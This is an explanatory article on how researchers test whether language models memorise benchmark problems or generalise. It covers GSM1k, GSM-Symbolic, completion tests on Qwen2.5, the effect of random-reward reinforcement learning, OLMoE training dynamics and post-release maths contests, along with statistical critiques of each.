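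The lack of a correlation on GSM8K does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models generalise. They define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a model that wrote nonsense would also count as generalising. Pythia solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, too few to show any trend in accuracy, so Wang and colleagues compared its written reasoning with the reference solutions instead. The result on TriviaQA is more convincing because the larger models could answer a fair share of the questions.

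A correlation doesn't prove that those documents taught the model the answers, so Wang and colleagues also sampled 50 documents for each question and estimated how much training on them had improved Pythia's predictions. Documents containing both phrases helped more than those containing only the answer phrase. In the largest model, the estimated effect was greatest for TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues did not report this check for GSM8K.

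They also had GPT-4o rewrite the models' instructions to be either more or less like the text in the Pile. On TriviaQA, all five models did better with the more familiar wording. The largest Pythia model, for example, scored 28.7 per cent instead of 23.2. On GSM8K, the models did better with the less familiar wording each time, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points. With 1,319 problems and accuracies below 8 per cent, each of those differences could easily be due to chance.

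## Testing released models on new and altered mathematics problems

Jelassi and colleagues could measure a generalisation gap because they knew which problems their models had trained on. For most released models, only the developer knows that. Outside researchers therefore let a benchmark's public test set stand in for the training problems and compare it with new problems of the same kind:

estimated gap = accuracy on public test problems − accuracy on comparable new problems

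A gap near zero can mean that the model never saw the public problems, or saw them but could have solved them anyway. A large gap is also ambiguous, because the new problems may be harder. Zhang and Emami avoided this by choosing seen and unseen questions at random from one source. This isn't possible with a test set that has been public for years, so researchers have to show separately that the public and new problems are equally difficult.

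### Minerva's twenty altered problems

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues did an early check of this kind on Minerva, a family of Google models with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The version with 62 billion parameters solved 43.4 per cent of the MATH test problems when they took the most common of 256 answers to each problem. They picked 20 of the solved problems at random and altered the wording or the numbers by hand. Problems that were easy for the model mostly stayed easy after the changes, and it was not clearly more accurate on the original versions.

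Choosing problems the model had already solved should slightly favour the originals even without memorisation, so this result is a little more convincing than it looks. However, 20 problems are too few to detect a moderate effect.

They also searched for the problems themselves. They took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the model's attempts agreed most, compared them with the mathematical web pages in the training data, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework sites, but none contained the problems. The search did not cover the scientific papers or the text that the underlying model had trained on earlier. In a third check, they discarded sampled solutions that resembled the official ones and repeated the vote. Accuracy held up even when they discarded fairly loose matches, so the model was not depending on recited solutions.

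### New problems written to match GSM8K

In 2024 the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K with 1,205 problems, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit, and the researchers discarded another 170 to match the size of the answers in GSM8K.

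Several tests checked whether GSM1k matches GSM8K in difficulty. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but models that old probably solved too few problems for this to be much of a test.

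The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model with around 75 per cent accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is a little over 3 points, so the largest drops are real but many of the small ones could be due to chance. A model whose score drops can still do more than recall answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

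The results for the leading models don't show that their training data were clean, because the test becomes less sensitive as models improve. By the formula from the previous section, a model that recalls half of the public problems has a gap of 25 points if it can solve 50 per cent of the others, but only 2.5 points if it can solve 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues lean towards ability as the explanation for these results, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

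They also checked whether the models with larger drops gave higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8K test problems. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and there were exceptions. One model had a large drop although it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had hardly any drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting similar training problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. The drop includes these effects, so it measures dependence on the benchmark in general, not just recall of its problems.

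### GSM-Symbolic and the argument over its drops

Changing the price of Betty's wallet from $100 to $120 changes the numbers in the solution but not the steps. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made changes like this in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filling each with 50 sets of names and numbers. This gave them 50 altered versions of the same 100-question test. They also made a set in which each problem has an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models they tested.

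| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Altered, with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the altered versions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. They suggest contamination as one explanation, but also conclude that the models copy reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically.

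Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argue that most of the drops could be due to chance. The original statistical test treated scores such as Phi-3.5-mini's 88 per cent as exact. That score comes from only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is more than the drop of 5.9. When they allowed for this, only three models did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the published table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same average and spread on the altered questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error.

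The variation between the 50 versions is also about what one would expect from chance, though Mirzadeh and colleagues call it striking. If a model has an 82 per cent probability of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

Another objection is that the altered questions may be harder. In the template that the paper prints, one quantity is 62 in the original question but 100 to 500 in the altered ones, and the answer rises from 14 to between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different sizes. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 per cent with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the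 drop observed for this model, but the difference for Llama 3 was only 0.8 points, and the estimate covers a single template. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that two other models add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

Comparing each altered question with its own original would be more sensitive than comparing overall scores. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-test of 20 open models, allowed for differences between questions in this way and still found many of the drops statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset. The evidence that changing the numbers reveals memorised answers is therefore weak, except perhaps for a few models. Even the undisputed part of the table is hard to explain by recall alone, because a model that only repeated memorised answers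 would get nearly all the altered questions wrong.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that this effect is significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. Both o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. They can't have recalled 185 as the answer to this problem, so the mistake suggests a habit of using every number, perhaps learned from training problems in which nearly every number matters. This is a failure of generalisation, and it would occur even if the models had never seen GSM8K's test problems. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

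### Finishing a problem from its opening

Altered problems can reveal memorisation only through a drop in accuracy. A more direct test is to give a model the opening of a test problem and check whether it writes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH test problems. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then solved the problem correctly. A Llama model of similar size generated a different problem.

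The table shows how often each model reproduced the last 40 per cent of a problem exactly. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, so the newer problems are needed for comparison. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B 80 per cent of each problem, it completed 5 of the 30 from AIME 2025, which it can't have seen. With only 60 per cent shown, guessing no longer worked on the new problems, but the model still completed more than half of MATH-500. It also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these unfinished MATH-500 problems, compared with 2 per cent for LiveMathBench, so it must have learned many of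 the answers along with the questions.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the test and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama. It also reports that the later Qwen3 models often answer unfinished problems from MATH-500 and a 2023 AMC contest but rarely those from AIME 2025.

Contamination differs greatly between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 university-level problems that the Minerva researchers had collected, although these had been public since 2022. A model may fail to complete a problem even if its training data included a reworded copy. The test shows that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data, but not how much lower its MATH-500 score would be otherwise, since a model that can complete a problem may also be able to solve it without recalling the answer.

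### Improvement from random rewards

These results help to explain why several groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random or wrong. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B using coin tosses as rewards, while Llama 3.1 gained little or got worse.

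The researchers had first tested the model with a chat format it had not been trained on, which made its starting accuracy much lower than its accuracy without that format. Much of the apparent learning was the model adapting to the format.

That left two explanations for the rest. Qwen might be recalling MATH-500 solutions, or it might be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any further training. To distinguish between them, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, with 5 or 10 steps in each problem. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which faded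 on the 10-step ones. When they reversed the rewards, so that wrong answers earned a reward of 1, accuracy collapsed.

They also propose a mechanism by which random rewards could favour memorised solutions. The training method, GRPO, limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20 per cent of its old value. Within these limits, the effects of random rewards cancel out on average. Below the lower limit, the average update pushes the probability back up, and above the upper limit it pushes the probability back down. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no overall tendency to move. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains, so random rewards raise the probability of tokens that were already likely, and memorised solutions consist largely of such tokens.

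Wu and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their experiment rules out mathematical ability as the explanation. Their arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than contamination. The answers are long decimals, and the rewards gave partial credit for close answers, which the MATH-500 rewards did not. The proposed mechanism would also strengthen any solution the model was already confident about, whether it had memorised it or could work it out easily. New competition problems at the level of MATH-500 would have made a better comparison.

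A more secure, practical conclusion is that a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that a training method teaches mathematics, unless the gain also appears on new problems or in other families of models. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards did help in the experiment on problems the model had never seen.

### Checking the actual training text

The training data of a few open models is public, so researchers don't have to infer what was in it. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied one such model, OLMoE, a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters. Its developers published its training text and copies of the model saved during training. Li, Fan and Zhou tracked 10,000 training passages in each of four areas, including mathematics and code, across ten of these copies. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it had fallen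 to a low level and stayed there. They then fine-tuned each copy lightly to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks.

The model memorised different passages at different times, and its benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after it had memorised many of them. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for common sense and specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues matched groups of mathematics training passages with similar test questions, and found that the model took longer to do well on the questions whose matching passages it had memorised later. They call this "local grokking" because it resembles the delayed generalisation seen in small models but happens at a different time for each group.

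They also looked at which experts processed each passage in successive layers. Early in training, similar passages often went through quite different experts. The routes these passages took grew more alike even after the loss had levelled off, which suggests that the model was still learning common ways to process them.

However, a low loss does not necessarily mean that the model has memorised the text. OLMoE was trained on most of its text about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can level off before the model has reached that passage in training, in which case it is predicting the passage from what it learned elsewhere. Morris and colleagues used a reference model to subtract this kind of prediction, but the OLMoE study makes no such correction. Some delay is also to be expected because loss changes smoothly, while benchmark questions count only as right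 or wrong. A model can improve gradually at every step of a problem for a long time before it gets the whole answer right.

The study therefore gives evidence about the order in which abilities appear, but it does not show that a model has to memorise mathematics before it can generalise, or measure how much of OLMoE's benchmark accuracy comes from recall. Because the training text is available, researchers could measure a released model's generalisation gap by comparing its accuracy on problems found in that text with its accuracy on similar problems missing from it.

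### Contests held after a model's release

Contests supply new problems that experts have checked for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on each contest within days of its release, with four attempts at every problem. A model released before the contest cannot have trained on its problems.

They looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose the top tenth of contestants solved 11 of 15 problems one year and 10 the next. A model that solves 10 of the second year's problems should then solve about 11 of the first year's. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B, a Qwen model, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students.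 The method assumes that a contest which is harder for people is equally harder for models. This may not hold exactly, but only a very large mismatch would produce a 40-point excess.

New contests can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool and found such matches for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most were easy problems that hardly affected the results.

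Models released before September 2024 solved less than 10 per cent of the HMMT 2025 problems. OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to reason at length did much better. Some of these came out before the contest, so recalled solutions can't explain the improvement. By autumn 2025 the leading models averaged about 91 per cent over four contests. GPT-5 scored 95.0 per cent on AIME and 88.3 per cent on HMMT, compared with 84.4 and 66.8 per cent for the top 1 per cent of human contestants. But GPT-5 came out after all four contests, so its release date doesn't rule out recalled solutions.

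The number of problems limits how finely a contest can rank models. The top three models were less than one point apart, while Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5's average a margin of error of 2.4 points. To get that margin, they count four attempts at one problem as attempts at four different problems. If a model tends to solve a problem every time or not at all, the margin for a new set of contests is closer to 5 points.

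Contests that require proofs are a harder test, because a model can't succeed by recalling a numerical answer. GPT-5 earned 16 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems in this evaluation, three short of a bronze medal, even though the researchers had it choose the best of 32 proofs for each problem.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A year later, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. Unlike contest problems, whose solutions are known and soon appear online, open problems have no known solution. A model that solves one can't have recalled the solution from its training text, unless it was in an obscure paper that specialists had missed. Searching the literature for such a paper is a much smaller task than searching trillions of training tokens for every rewording of a test question.

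The strongest models can therefore produce mathematics that was not in their training data. They still depend on memory, since a proof uses known theorems and techniques. The new part is how these are chosen and combined, and mathematicians working with the model may make some of those choices.

A model that has solved an open problem can still have unreliable benchmark scores. A system may make many long attempts at a single open problem, while a benchmark score usually comes from one or a few short attempts at each of hundreds of problems. A model can also solve some problems by reasoning and recall the answers to others. If it can work out 95 per cent of a benchmark and has memorised the answers to half of the problems, it will score about 97.5 per cent. The extra 2.5 points should hardly change our view of its mathematical ability, but they would be enough to move it past better models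 in a ranking as close as the one for the 2025 contests.
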